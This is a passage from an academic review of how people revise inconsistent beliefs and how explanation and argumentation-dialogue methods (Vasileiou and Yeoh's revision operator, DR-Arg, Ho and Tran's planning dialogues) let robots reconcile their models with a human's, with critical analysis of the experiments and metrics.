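Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, describe an earlier study in which participants read that a viper's bite kills and that a viper had bitten someone who survived. Participants tended to conclude that the person had received an antidote or was wearing heavy clothing, rather than that the bite isn't always deadly or that the viper never bit anyone. They still preferred the first two answers when they could compare all four. *Reasoning about possibilities* reports the same preference for a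 pilot who falls from a plane and lives. People suggest that he landed in deep snow or that the plane was on the ground.

People also tend to give up rules before facts. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave participants an if-then statement, a specific fact and the conclusion that follows from them, and then contradicted the conclusion. Participants abandoned the if-then statement more readily than the fact. Gärdenfors, by contrast, advised keeping general laws and dropping particular facts.

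The 2015 experiments provide the clearest evidence that people give up more than they need to. Participants read three short statements, for example that David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. They then learned that one of the events hadn't happened. In an experiment with 20 people, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird asked only about the other two events. When the first event in such a chain hadn't happened, participants accepted the second in 15% of cases and the third in 20%. When the last event hadn't happened, they accepted the first in 90% of cases and the second in 70%. When the three events were unrelated, they accepted the remaining two in 94% of cases. Another 24 people rated how likely the events were, with similar results.

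The shelf could have collapsed without the book, and the text had reported the collapse separately, so participants did not have to reject the collapse. But they may have read the three sentences as a single story and distrusted all of it because of the correction. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that such sparse descriptions are artificial. If the effect also occurs with plans, which are causal chains too, a person who hears that a robot skipped an early step may stop believing that the later steps happened.

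It is less clear whether people explain a contradiction before they revise their beliefs. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, proposed that people retract a belief first and then look for an explanation. *Motivated explanation* illustrates their theory with the example of Paolo, who has gone to get the car and should be back in five minutes. When he doesn't return, people notice the conflict, withdraw one of their premises and then work out what has kept him. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *Cognitive changes from explanations*, argued that people explain first and then revise. In two experiments, people who already had an explanation in mind were faster to modify the inconsistent statements. This suggests that explanations make revision easier, but people could still revise without one.

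People don't necessarily prefer short explanations. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, although two events together can't be more probable than either one by itself. An agent that tries to use as few formulas as possible in its explanation may therefore leave out something that would have made it more convincing.

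### Explanation-guided revision

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, turned the psychologists' idea into a revision operator. The human first adds the whole explanation to her knowledge base, then removes a set of formulas Σ:

KB_H ⊙ ε = (KB_H ∪ ε) \ Σ.

The formulas that remain after the person removes Σ must be consistent and still entail φ. Unlike an MCS, Σ can include formulas she did not need to remove. If the explanation contradicts nothing she believes, Σ is empty. The explanation must entail φ by itself, as in the 2020 definition of reconciliation.

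In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well, because he has a coping strategy and worried people who have one don't get insomnia. With C for Charlie and D for Diana, and the general rule written out for each of them, this becomes

KB_H = {worried(C), worried(D), worried(C) → insomnia(C), worried(D) → insomnia(D)}

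ε = {worried(C), copes(C), worried(C) ∧ copes(C) → ¬insomnia(C)}

φ = ¬insomnia(C).

Alice needs all three formulas in ε to conclude that Charlie sleeps well, so she has to give up the rule that his worry causes insomnia. The operator lets her keep or drop each of her two formulas about Diana.

Vasileiou and Yeoh measure the change by counting the simple statements, such as "Diana has insomnia", that Alice starts or stops believing. They divide this count by the number of simple statements she believes before or after the revision, which is six here.

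| What Alice gives up | What she then believes about Diana | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for Charlie | She is worried and has insomnia | 3/6 |
| The rule for both | She is worried | 4/6 |
| The rule for Charlie, and that Diana is worried | Nothing definite | 5/6 |
| The rule for both, and that Diana is worried | Nothing definite | 5/6 |

The second row is Vasileiou and Yeoh's example of a non-minimal revision. Someone could easily reason that if Charlie can be worried and sleep well, perhaps Diana can too. The last two rows are much less plausible, because Charlie's coping strategy is no reason to doubt that Diana is worried, but the definition allows them too. Vasileiou and Yeoh say the choice depends on a person's existing beliefs, scepticism and openness to new information, and leave the question to future work. The operator therefore limits what Alice might believe but doesn't predict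 which of the four revisions she will make.

Under the 2024 operator, Alice always ends up accepting Bob's claim. Vasileiou and Yeoh contrast this operator with one that Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari published in 2002, which lets a person reject both the explanation and the claim.

### The experiments

Vasileiou and Yeoh ran two experiments in 2024. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reported three, but the first appears to use the same data as the first 2024 experiment, because the number of participants and the counts are identical. All participants were fluent English speakers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies.

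Participants read statements from two or three speakers, followed by a fact that they were to treat as certainly true. In one problem, the speakers gave two rules, that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that worried people have insomnia, and said that Alice was worried. The fact was that Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. Some problems had only one rule, and in others the fact contradicted what followed from both rules.

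In the first experiment, participants explained the contradiction in their own words. The researchers counted an explanation as minimal if it denied the specific statement, for example by suggesting that Alice wasn't worried. They counted it as non-minimal if it denied a rule or described a disabling condition, a circumstance in which the rule fails. For example, people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when worried.

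For the next experiment, the researchers took some of the most plausible disabling conditions from these answers and gave them to new participants as explanations. The participants then wrote which of the speakers' statements they would keep, discard or alter. The 2024 version left out the problems with a single rule, and the 2025 version included them.

The last experiment replaced each general rule with four statements about particular cases. For example, participants read separate statements about orange juice and cola, for Tom and for Sarah, instead of the rule that sugary drinks give people energy. This time, a revision counted as non-minimal if it changed more statements than necessary to restore consistency.

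| Experiment | Participants | Responses classified | Non-minimal: one rule | Non-minimal: two rules, one contradicted | Non-minimal: two rules, both contradicted | Non-minimal: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own explanations | 62 | 499 (89%) | 82% | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| Explanation supplied, 2024 | 60 | 313 (87%) | Not tested | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| Explanation supplied, 2025 | 60 | 483 (89%) | 79% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
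| Particular cases, 2025 | 60 | 472 (87%) | 72% | 65% | 64% | 67% |

Some of the unclassified responses were too vague to code, but in the experiments on revision others left the contradiction in place, for instance by keeping every statement, even though AGM and the explanation-guided operator both assume that people restore consistency. *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people found inconsistencies harder to detect after explaining one. A person with a satisfying explanation may therefore change too little and not notice that her beliefs still conflict.

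### What counts as a minimal change

The first three rows of the table show that people mostly revised rules instead of facts. Whether this contradicts the assumption of minimal change depends on how one measures change. Vasileiou and Yeoh treat giving up a rule as the larger change because the rule also supports conclusions about other people. But reconciliation methods usually require only that the human remove no formula needlessly, and dropping either the rule or the fact meets that requirement. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that classical revision of belief bases treats both revisions as equally valid.

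Which revision counts as minimal also depends on how the researchers represent a person's beliefs. If Alice's rule about worry is a single formula covering everyone, she can't give it up for Charlie and keep it for Diana, so the "non-minimal" revision in the second row of the Charlie table becomes the smallest one available. *Belief Revision as Propositional Update*, a technical report on five experiments, makes this general point.

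The coding also counts altering a rule as non-minimal, even when the person only adds an exception. Someone who decides that worried people have insomnia unless they have a coping strategy keeps nearly all of the old rule. A logic program could express this as a small correction, but in the experiments it counts the same as giving up the rule.

The number of changes is more informative, though it also needs care. In the 2024 experiment, participants made about 1.7 changes when the fact contradicted one of two rules, and a single change would have been enough. When it contradicted both, the average was about 2, which is exactly what someone needs if she keeps the specific statement and revises both rules. (The paper's table and text give slightly different averages.)

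The experiment with particular cases is the best test because dropping a statement about Tom doesn't automatically affect Sarah. Participants made an average of 2.14 changes in the one-rule problems, where one was enough. In the two-rule problems, they averaged 2.87 changes when one was enough and 3.81 when at most two were necessary.

Even here, some of the extra changes may be justified. In one problem, orange juice failed to give Tom energy, and the explanation was that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. If Tom has such a disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so a participant who revises both statements about Tom has a good reason for both changes. If she also doubts that orange juice gives Sarah energy, she goes further than the explanation supports, but an average number of changes doesn't separate that revision from the justified ones.

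The supplied explanations also differed from those in the formal definition. Each described a condition under which a rule fails or may fail, without stating that the condition applied. For example, participants learned that coping strategies can help worried people concentrate, but not that Alice had one. Such an explanation doesn't entail the fact, so the experiments didn't test the operator as Vasileiou and Yeoh define it. All the supplied explanations pointed to a fault in a rule, so it is unsurprising that participants revised rules. An explanation such as "the label was wrong and the drink contained no sugar" might have led them to give up the fact instead. The first experiment avoids this problem because participants chose their own explanations, but most of its rules were everyday generalisations with familiar exceptions.

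None of the experiments shows how readily people accept an explanation from an agent. The researchers told participants that the new fact was true and that the explanations came from a trustworthy source. The beliefs were sentences that participants had just read and had no stake in. Someone who has worked with a machine for years may defend her own rule about it much harder, or reject the explanation.

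### Predicting what a person will believe next

There is fairly strong evidence that people often revise rules before facts, at least for short texts about everyday matters. Weaker evidence suggests that they also give up more than they need to, which is enough to make it unsafe to predict minimal change.

An agent can misjudge what a human believes after a single explanation. For example, a human may have learned that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving. She then sees it shift a few centimetres with its arm out, and the agent explains that very short moves are safe. If the agent assumes minimal change, it adds one exception to its estimate of KB_H and expects her to keep the rule for longer drives. But she may have concluded that the arm doesn't matter. The next time Fetch tucks its arm before a long drive, the agent doesn't explain why, because it assumes she already knows, and she again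 thinks the robot is wasting effort. The shortest explanations are the most prone to this error because they leave out whatever the agent thinks the human already believes.

Explanation-guided revision allows her either to keep the rule for longer drives or to drop it, so replacing minimal change with it wouldn't solve the problem. The agent also couldn't assume that people always change more than necessary, since a third of the classified responses in the experiment with particular cases were minimal. It would be safer for the agent to treat both outcomes as possible and ask her whether she still thinks Fetch needs to tuck its arm for a long drive.

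## Reconciliation by argument and counterargument

If the human can question the agent's reasons and object to them, the agent no longer has to work out in advance what the human believes. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents DR-Arg, a method based on this idea. The human asks about a decision, the agent gives its reasons, and each can then challenge the other's reasons until the human has nothing left to ask or dispute. Neither has access to the other's knowledge base. Vasileiou and colleagues chose this format because psychological research suggests that people learn and understand better when they argue about something.

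In this kind of dialogue, the agent is the explainer, with knowledge base KB_A, and the human is the explainee, with knowledge base KB_H. KB_H represents the human's understanding of the agent's knowledge and can be empty. The goal is for KB_H to entail every claim the human asks about. Vasileiou and colleagues count this as understanding the agent's decision, even if the human still disagrees with it.

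### Arguments and counterarguments

An argument ⟨Φ, φ⟩ consists of a set of premises Φ and a claim φ. The premises must be consistent and entail the claim, and no proper subset of them may entail it. An argument that the agent draws from KB_A is therefore a monolithic explanation.

A second argument ⟨Ψ, ψ⟩ is a counterargument to the first if Φ ∪ Ψ is contradictory. Suppose the agent argues that it can use a corridor because the door is open, its battery is charged, and these two things are enough. The human could reply that bins are blocking the corridor, which disputes the claim, or that nobody has charged the battery since Friday, which disputes a premise. The definition is symmetric, so the agent's argument is also a counterargument to each of the human's replies. The definition doesn't determine which of two conflicting arguments is better.

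### The four moves

The explainee opens the dialogue by asking about a claim that KB_A entails and KB_H doesn't. The two parties then take turns, each making one of four moves.

| Move | Who can make it | When they can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Query φ | Explainee | φ is a premise that the explainer has used, she hasn't asked about it before, and KB_H doesn't entail it |
| Support φ | Explainer | The explainee has just queried φ, and KB_A provides an argument for φ that the explainer hasn't used |
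| Refute φ | Either | φ is a premise or the claim of an argument by the other party, and the speaker has an unused counterargument |
| Understand | Either | The speaker can't make any other move |

A party often has more than one possible move, so each follows a fixed order of preference. The explainee refutes if she can and otherwise queries. The explainer supports if it can and otherwise refutes. If several arguments would work, the speaker picks the one with the fewest premises. The dialogue ends when the explainee makes the understand move. If the explainer makes it, the explainee can still continue.

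Every question and argument goes into a public record, which Vasileiou and colleagues compare to a chat log. The record stops the parties from repeating themselves and lets each build refutations from its own formulas and anything the other has stated. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh have since proposed that an agent use such a record to estimate KB_H, but DR-Arg itself does not do this.

An earlier version of the method, *DR-HAI* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), called the last move "agree-to-disagree". Under either name, the move only acknowledges what the other party has put forward. The explainee can make it only when she has run out of questions and counterarguments, so she cannot end the dialogue early or report that she is still confused.

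### A dialogue in nine moves

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the method with these two knowledge bases:

KB_A = {a, b, a ∧ b → c, d, d → ¬e, f, f → d}

KB_H = {e, e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f}.

The letters have no meaning in the paper, but we can continue the story of the corridor:

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | The corridor door is open |
| *b* | The robot's battery is charged |
| *c* | The robot can use the corridor |
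| *d* | The bins are outside |
| *e* | The bins are blocking the corridor |
| *f* | The porter has been round |
| *g* | Today is Sunday |

The agent believes that the porter has done his round and that he puts the bins outside. The human believes that the bins are in the corridor. She also knows that on Sundays the porter shuts the door after his round, so an open door on a Sunday means he hasn't done it. KB_A entails *c*, and KB_H entails ¬c.

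| Move | What happens | Premises added to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The explainee queries *c* | None |
| 2 | The explainer supports *c* | a, b, a ∧ b → c |
| 3 | The explainee refutes *c* | e, e → ¬c |
| 4 | The explainer refutes *e* | d, d → ¬e |
| 5 | The explainee queries *d* | None |
| 6 | The explainer supports *d* | f, f → d |
| 7 | The explainee refutes *f* | g, a, g ∧ a → ¬f |
| 8 | The explainer makes the understand move | None |
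| 9 | The explainee makes the understand move | None |

In the seventh move, the human uses the agent's statement, from its first argument, that the door was open. She had no belief of her own about the door. Together with what she knows about Sundays, the open door implies that the porter hasn't been. This undermines the agent's reason for thinking that the bins are outside, and the agent has no reply.

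The printed dialogue does not follow strictly from the protocol's rules. By the definition above, every consistent formula is an argument for itself, so an agent that prefers the shortest argument would answer the query about *d* with *d* alone. After the seventh move it could restate *f* in the same way. Even if we exclude such arguments, the agent could refute *e* again by deriving ¬e from *f*, and the human could still ask why the agent believes that the door is open. So under the protocol as written, neither party may make the understand move yet.

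### Understanding, persuasion and information-seeking

Walton and Krabbe (1995) classified dialogues by what the participants know at the start and what they want to achieve. *DR-HAI* compares three of their types with a new one, which Vasileiou and colleagues call dialectical reconciliation.

| Type of dialogue | Situation at the start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical reconciliation | The explainer's knowledge base entails φ and the explainee's doesn't | The explainee's knowledge base entails φ |
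| Persuasion | One party's knowledge base entails φ and the other's entails ¬φ | The other party's knowledge base entails φ |
| Information-seeking | One party's knowledge base entails φ and the asker's doesn't | φ is consistent with the asker's knowledge base |
| Inquiry | Neither knowledge base entails φ | The two knowledge bases together entail φ |

Vasileiou and colleagues show the difference by running the same example through two protocols by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud. In the persuasion dialogue, the explainer asserts *c* and the explainee asserts ¬c. When the explainer asks for her reasons, she gives *e* and e → ¬c. The explainer denies *e*, and she repeats it. When the explainer challenges her again, she can only offer *e* as its own justification, and the dialogue ends without persuading her.

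In the information-seeking dialogue, the explainee asks about *c* and hears the same three premises as in the second move above. She accepts each in turn because she has no argument against it. Together the premises imply *c*, which her other beliefs contradict, but the protocol does not let her object. In dialectical reconciliation, she can object and the explainer can respond with further reasons.

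The goals of reconciliation and persuasion are nevertheless the same formula, so the difference between understanding and agreement depends on what KB_H represents. If it represents only what the explainee thinks the agent knows, she can believe that *c* follows from the agent's beliefs without believing *c*. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that she then has no reason to resist anything the agent tells her, since the agent is the authority on its own knowledge.

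But then it is unclear why she would argue. Her last counterargument would mean "I thought you believed that an open door on a Sunday shows the porter hasn't been". The agent could settle the matter by replying that it doesn't believe this, but none of the four moves lets it do so. Her counterarguments make more sense if KB_H describes the building. In that case, changing KB_H until it entails *c* means persuading her to change her mind about the building.

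### Measuring how well the human understands

Vasileiou and colleagues approximate the explainee's understanding by the similarity between the two knowledge bases. They use a weighted average of two scores, one for the formulas themselves and the other for what follows from them:

Σ = α · 2|KB_H ∩ KB_A| / (|KB_H| + |KB_A|) + (1 − α) · 2|B_H ∩ B_A| / (|B_H| + |B_A|).

Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. B_H and B_A each contain the simple statements, or their negations, that the corresponding knowledge base entails. The constant α, between 0 and 1, weights the two scores and is 0.5 in the example. Both scores range from 0, if the parties have nothing in common, to 1, if they have everything in common.

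Before the dialogue, the similarity is 0. Afterwards, the explainee adds the premises of the explainer's arguments to KB_H, starting with the most recent argument, until KB_H entails both *c* and *d*, the two claims she asked about. Where these premises contradict her beliefs, she gives up a minimal set of her own formulas. (The paper calls this an update, although in the terms of belief change it is a revision.) She ends up with

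{e → ¬c, g, a, b, a ∧ b → c, d, d → ¬e, f, f → d}.

She has given up her belief that the bins are in the way and her rule about Sundays. Seven of her nine formulas are also in KB_A, so the first score is 14/16. KB_A entails six simple statements or negations, all of which she now accepts, and she also believes that it is Sunday. The second score is therefore 12/13, and the average is 0.90.

The earlier logical method instead produces a single explanation, which adds *a*, *b* and a ∧ b → c to her beliefs and removes *e*. Vasileiou and colleagues report a similarity of 0.50 for this. Their calculation omits ¬e, which she can now also infer because a corridor that the robot can use can't be blocked by bins. Including ¬e gives scores of 6/13 and 8/12, which average 0.56.

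The single explanation leaves her with a strange set of beliefs. She thinks the porter hasn't been round, because she has kept her rule about Sundays. She also thinks the bins aren't there, because the agent has told her enough to conclude that it can use the corridor, but she has no idea who moved them. The dialogue gives her the agent's actual reason, which is an advantage for someone who wants to know how the agent reached its conclusion.

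However, the agent states all seven formulas of KB_A during the dialogue. It could have reached the same score of 0.90 by listing them in one message. The earlier method was designed to convey as little information as possible, so a measure that rises with every formula the human adopts from the agent is bound to favour the dialogue.

The measure also lowers the human's score for knowing things the agent doesn't. She falls 0.10 short of 1 because she believes that it is Sunday and that bins in the corridor would stop the robot. The agent has no view on either, and both may well be true, but she would have to drop both beliefs to score 1.

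### Why every dialogue ends, and why it always succeeds

Vasileiou and colleagues prove two theorems about DR-Arg. The first is that every dialogue ends. Both knowledge bases are finite, so the parties have a limited number of different questions and arguments, and they can't repeat any. (This requires treating logically equivalent claims as the same, because one set of premises entails infinitely many differently worded claims.) Neither party can get stuck, because a party with no other move can always make the understand move. Eventually the explainee has no other move left and ends the dialogue.

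The second theorem is that every dialogue succeeds, meaning that adding some of the explainer's arguments to KB_H can make it entail all the claims the explainee asked about. This holds because KB_A entails each of those claims, so the explainer has an argument for each. The premises of these arguments all come from KB_A, which is consistent, so they can't contradict one another. If adding them to KB_H causes a contradiction, it must involve at least one of the explainee's original formulas, and she can restore consistency by removing only formulas of her own. The explainer's premises all stay, and the claims follow from them.

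This proof doesn't use the explainee's counterarguments, so the theorem holds however many objections she raises, even if the agent answers none of them. In the example, she shows that the agent's belief about the porter conflicts with an open door on a Sunday, and the agent can't answer. The dialogue still counts as a success because she then gives up the rule her objection relied on. She could equally have kept the rule and given up her belief that it is Sunday.

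KB_A is unchanged at the end. Other argument frameworks let both parties' views affect the outcome, but here the agent keeps its conclusions whatever it hears. Suppose the human is right about Sundays and the porter hasn't come. She has told the agent exactly why its plan may fail, but by the definition of success she now accepts that the corridor is clear, and the agent sets off towards the bins.

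Defining success differently would avoid this. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, a dialogue succeeds only if the claim under discussion is acceptable by one of three standard tests from argumentation theory. Broadly, a claim passes such a test if the arguments for it can be defended against the arguments that attack it. If the agent had no answer to the point about Sundays, its case for *d* would fail. A human could then treat a successful dialogue as some evidence for the claim, which isn't possible in DR-Arg because success there is guaranteed in advance.

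The timing of the revision can also change the course of the argument. Vasileiou and colleagues have the explainee change her beliefs only after the dialogue and maintain that doing so earlier would make no difference, but in their own example it would. If she accepts the explainer's first argument as soon as she hears it and gives up *e* to stay consistent, she has no counterargument for the third move. She also has no questions, because she now believes all three premises. The dialogue stops there, and her beliefs are the same as after the single explanation. The longer exchange depends on her keeping her own view until the discussion is over.

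### Tests on generated knowledge bases

Vasileiou and colleagues first tested DR-Arg with programs playing both parts. For each pair of knowledge bases, they generated a random inconsistent set of formulas and removed a minimal correction set, which left a consistent KB_A. They built part of KB_H from the removed formulas and, where they needed more, from negations of formulas in KB_A. They then added formulas shared by both parties, as long as KB_H stayed consistent. The proportion of conflicting material ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Each dialogue began with one claim that KB_A entailed and KB_H didn't.

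They tried 16 sizes, from 200 to 800,000 formulas, with four levels of conflict each. The results are averages over five runs, with a limit of 900 seconds. These are six of the 64 combinations, including the two in which the single explanation did better:

| Formulas | Conflict | Time | Moves | Gain in similarity from dialogue | Gain from single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.05 s | 21 | 11.5% | 9.0% |
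| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 s | 5 | 0.53% | 0.83% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 21.7 s | 9 | 0.10% | 0.75% |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 172.5 s | 155 | 39.3% | 19.5% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 739 s | 402 | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 863 s | 556 | 67.6% | 37.8% |

The dialogue outperformed the single explanation in 62 of the 64 combinations, though the paper claims it did so consistently. Both exceptions were short dialogues. In one of them, with 20,000 formulas and a conflict level of 0.4, the single explanation gained more than seven times as much as the dialogue, although both gains were tiny.

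We would expect this overall pattern from the measure. The gain tends to grow with how often the explainee adds to her knowledge base, since everything she adds from KB_A makes the two knowledge bases more alike. More conflict also leaves more room for improvement, because the parties start with less in common. The formulas are random, so neither party is objectively right, and moving KB_H towards KB_A counts as progress by definition.

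The computing times are good for knowledge bases of this size, but they don't include the time the parties would need to communicate. At ten seconds per move, a dialogue of 556 moves would take more than an hour and a half. Even the smallest knowledge bases, with 200 formulas, led to dialogues of 9 to 21 moves.

### A study with a disconnected robot

Vasileiou and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a study with human participants. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, and 97 finished. All were proficient in English and had at least an undergraduate education. Each earned $2.50, plus up to $2 for correct answers to questions at the end.

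Participants read a fictional scenario in which they had bought a cleaning robot, Roomie, a month earlier with a full package of services. They had just unpacked it and connected it to the internet by cable. A red icon showed that it was disconnected, but the app showed that it was connected, and a light was flashing next to the robot's internet port. In fact, the licence for the wired connection had expired, the app was out of date, and the flashing light meant that the battery was low.

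Every participant first asked Roomie why it was disconnected. One group received a single explanation, which the 2021 hitting-set method had computed on the assumption that people knew only what the introduction told them. The other group could respond to Roomie's answers by choosing from four ready-made questions, and stop whenever they liked. Both groups then answered four multiple-choice questions about the causes of the problem and rated their satisfaction.

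| Group | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, and the difference in comprehension was very large. But the score of 0.30 is suspiciously low, because each question had four options and someone who guessed at random would get one right on average. People in the first group must have been drawn towards wrong answers. The appendix to *DR-HAI* shows how this could have happened. The introduction suggested that the light was flashing because the port was in use, and "Internet port was in use" was one of the incorrect options for that question.

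The two groups also received different amounts of information. The final questions covered the hardware lock, the licence, the battery and the app. The dialogue group could ask about these, while the other group had only one short explanation. When the paper introduces the story, Roomie's brief explanation mentions both the outdated app and the expired licence. People who had read that would probably have scored much higher than 0.30, so the explanation used in the study seems to have contained less.

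The scores within the dialogue group fit this interpretation. People who asked one question got about one answer right, and people who asked more got about three right. They chose when to stop, so those who continued may also have been more interested or careful. For both reasons, their higher scores aren't evidence that arguing helps people understand. Testing that would require a third group that received all the same facts in a single message.

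The satisfaction scores have a similar problem. Participants rated three statements, one of which was that they would have liked to ask more questions, and people in the single-explanation group hadn't been allowed to ask any. Another was that they had understood all the issues with Roomie, which depends on how much it had told them. The difference of 0.63 points may therefore reflect the lack of information as much as the format.

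The study does support the more modest conclusion that a single explanation can leave a person badly misinformed when the agent misjudges what she needs to know, and that being able to ask further questions lets her find out what is missing. People were willing to ask them, since 37 of the 48 asked more than one question.

The study leaves open whether people can take part in the kind of dialogue that DR-Arg defines. Participants picked their objections from a menu and didn't have to construct a counterargument or notice a contradiction between two of the robot's statements, as the human does in the corridor example. Roomie was also right about every fault, so no participant had a reason to correct it. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest using language models to turn formal arguments into ordinary language, which would make the agent's side easier to follow. Objections that aren't on the menu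 would also have to be translated into formulas before the agent could respond to them.

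## Dialogue when the agent does not know the human's model

An agent that misjudges what the human believes may correct the wrong mistake. Suppose block *a* is on top of block *b* on a table, and a robot hand has to get *b* on top of *a*. The robot plans to lift *a* off *b*, put *a* down, pick up *b* and stack it on *a*. The human wrongly believes that the hand can stack a block without holding it, so she expects a single step, stacking *b* on *a*. If the robot thinks her mistake is about picking up blocks, it will tell her that it can't pick up a block with another one on top. She already knew that, and her plan doesn't involve picking anything up, so the robot's plan still looks three steps too long to her. In the logical version, adding the explanation makes φ follow from the robot's estimate of KB_H but not from the real KB_H.

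DR-Arg avoids this problem by not using an estimate of the human's model. Other dialogue methods use the human's answers to infer what she believes or where she disagrees with the agent.

### Proposals and responses

In Ho and Tran's method, the agent searches for an explanation over a series of rounds. In each round, it sends the human a proposal (π, ε), where π is its optimal plan and ε is a possible explanation. The human tries out the changes in ε on her own model and sends one of four responses.

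| Response | What it means | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The plan is now optimal in her model | Stops |
| Redundant | Some of the changes tell her nothing new | Removes them and doesn't add them to later proposals |
| Not executable | The plan fails in her model, and she names the step and the fact responsible | Adds changes that would remove the obstacle |
| Better plan | She still has a shorter plan | Finds out why her plan fails in its own model, and adds changes that would make it fail in hers |

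The method assumes that the agent doesn't know the human's model, that the two parties share a vocabulary for facts and actions, that messages arrive without errors, and that both parties are truthful. Ho and Tran also treat the human's model as an approximation of the agent's, so the human can reply that she already knows something, but not that it is false.

In their blocks-world example, the human's model lacks three preconditions: the hand must be holding a block to stack it, a block must have nothing on top of it for the hand to pick it up, and a block must be on another block for the hand to lift it off.

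| Round | The robot's explanation for its four-step plan | The human's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A better plan: stack *b* on *a* |
| 2 | Stacking a block requires holding it | A better plan: pick up *b*, then stack it on *a* |
| 3 | In addition, picking up a block requires that nothing is on it | Acceptable |

After the first round, the robot checks the human's one-step plan in its own model and finds that the hand isn't holding *b*. Her plan may come from not knowing that stacking requires holding, or from thinking that the hand is already holding *b*. The robot queues a proposal for each possibility and one that covers both, and sends the smaller proposals first. If it had started by telling her that the hand wasn't holding *b*, she would have called this redundant, and the robot would have moved on to the other possibility.

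The robot can't tell that the human still doesn't know the precondition for lifting one block off another, because she accepts its plan anyway. Her mistake shows up in a later task, where *a* is on *b*, *b* is on *c*, and the goal is to have *c* on *b*. The robot needs six steps, but the human proposes a four-step plan that starts by lifting *a* off *c*, although *a* isn't on *c*.

A human can also reject the robot's plan because it fails in her model. Suppose she doesn't know that lifting *a* off *b* leaves *b* clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. In the three-block task, she replies that the robot can't lift *b* off *c* in the third step because *b* isn't clear. The robot's model also requires *b* to be clear for this step, so the robot looks for effects of earlier actions that her model may be missing. If the robot's model didn't have this precondition, the robot would tell her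 to remove it from hers.

### How the programs compute each move

Both parties use answer set programming. To find a plan, a solver looks for an answer set of a program that describes the task in *n* steps, and increases *n* until one exists. To check a plan, another program takes its actions as facts and derives the reasons why it fails. In simplified form, with h(X, t) for "X is true at step t", two of its rules are

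h(X, t+1) ← h(X, t), occurs(A, t), not deletes(A, X)

why(A, X, t) ← occurs(A, t), requires(A, X), not h(X, t).

The upper rule keeps a fact true unless the current action deletes it. The lower rule records that action A fails at step *t* because X isn't true. When the robot checks the human's one-step plan, the program derives `why(stack(b, a), holding(b), 1)`. Ordinary code then turns this reason into candidate changes. The human's side uses the same rules to check the robot's plan.

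The dialogue succeeds when the human accepts a proposal and fails when the robot's queue is empty. Ho and Tran sketch an argument that it always succeeds if the agent's task has a solution, because the two models have a finite number of differences and each time the human objects to the plan, the robot adds at least one larger proposal containing only changes that apply to her model. They also argue that the accepted explanation is minimal, because the robot makes smaller proposals first. But the robot queues every combination of the candidate changes, a strategy Ho and Tran call brute force, so ten candidates produce 1,023 proposals.

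The method was tested on 12 planning problems, with the human's model altered in six ways for each. A program played the human. The explanations contained between 2 and 41 changes, but the dialogues took only one to seven rounds (apparently not counting the opening one), since a single reply can reveal several missing actions. Planning took most of the time because both sides have to plan repeatedly. One block-stacking problem took 69 minutes, compared with 23 seconds for the search method of Chakraborti and colleagues, which starts with the human's model. On a rover problem that needed nine changes, however, the dialogue took 15 seconds and the search took 25 minutes, probably because the robot learns from the human's replies which differences matter, while the search has to find them without that help.

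### Estimating what the human believes

People are often unsure of what they believe, and a response such as "acceptable" doesn't convey this. In *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) therefore have the agent assign a probability to each situation the human might believe is the real one. The probabilities start out equal, and the agent adjusts them after each argument it and the human exchange.

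Let *p* be the probability that the human gives to the premises of an argument A, and let P(A) be the total probability of the situations in which those premises are all true. The new probability of a situation ω is

P′(ω) = p · P(ω) / P(A) if the premises are true in ω,

P′(ω) = (1 − p) · P(ω) / (1 − P(A)) if they are not.

For example, suppose the agent argues that a corridor is open, and that if it is open the robot can get through. The human's rating of this argument corresponds to a probability of 0.62. She then replies, with a probability of 0.9, that the corridor is closed.

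| Situation | At the start | After the agent's argument | After the human's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, robot gets through | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.083 |
| Open, robot doesn't get through | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| Closed, robot gets through | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |
| Closed, robot doesn't get through | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |

The agent's argument is true only in the top row, so that row gets a probability of 0.62 and the other rows share 0.38. The human's reply is true in the bottom two rows, which then share 0.9. The estimated probability that she thinks the robot can get through rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after the agent's argument and falls to 0.53 after her reply.

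The update always sets the probability of the latest argument's premises to exactly *p*, whatever the estimate was before. Earlier answers only affect how the probability is divided within each group of situations. This suits a person who changes her mind, but it also lets a careless answer override an earlier, more careful one.

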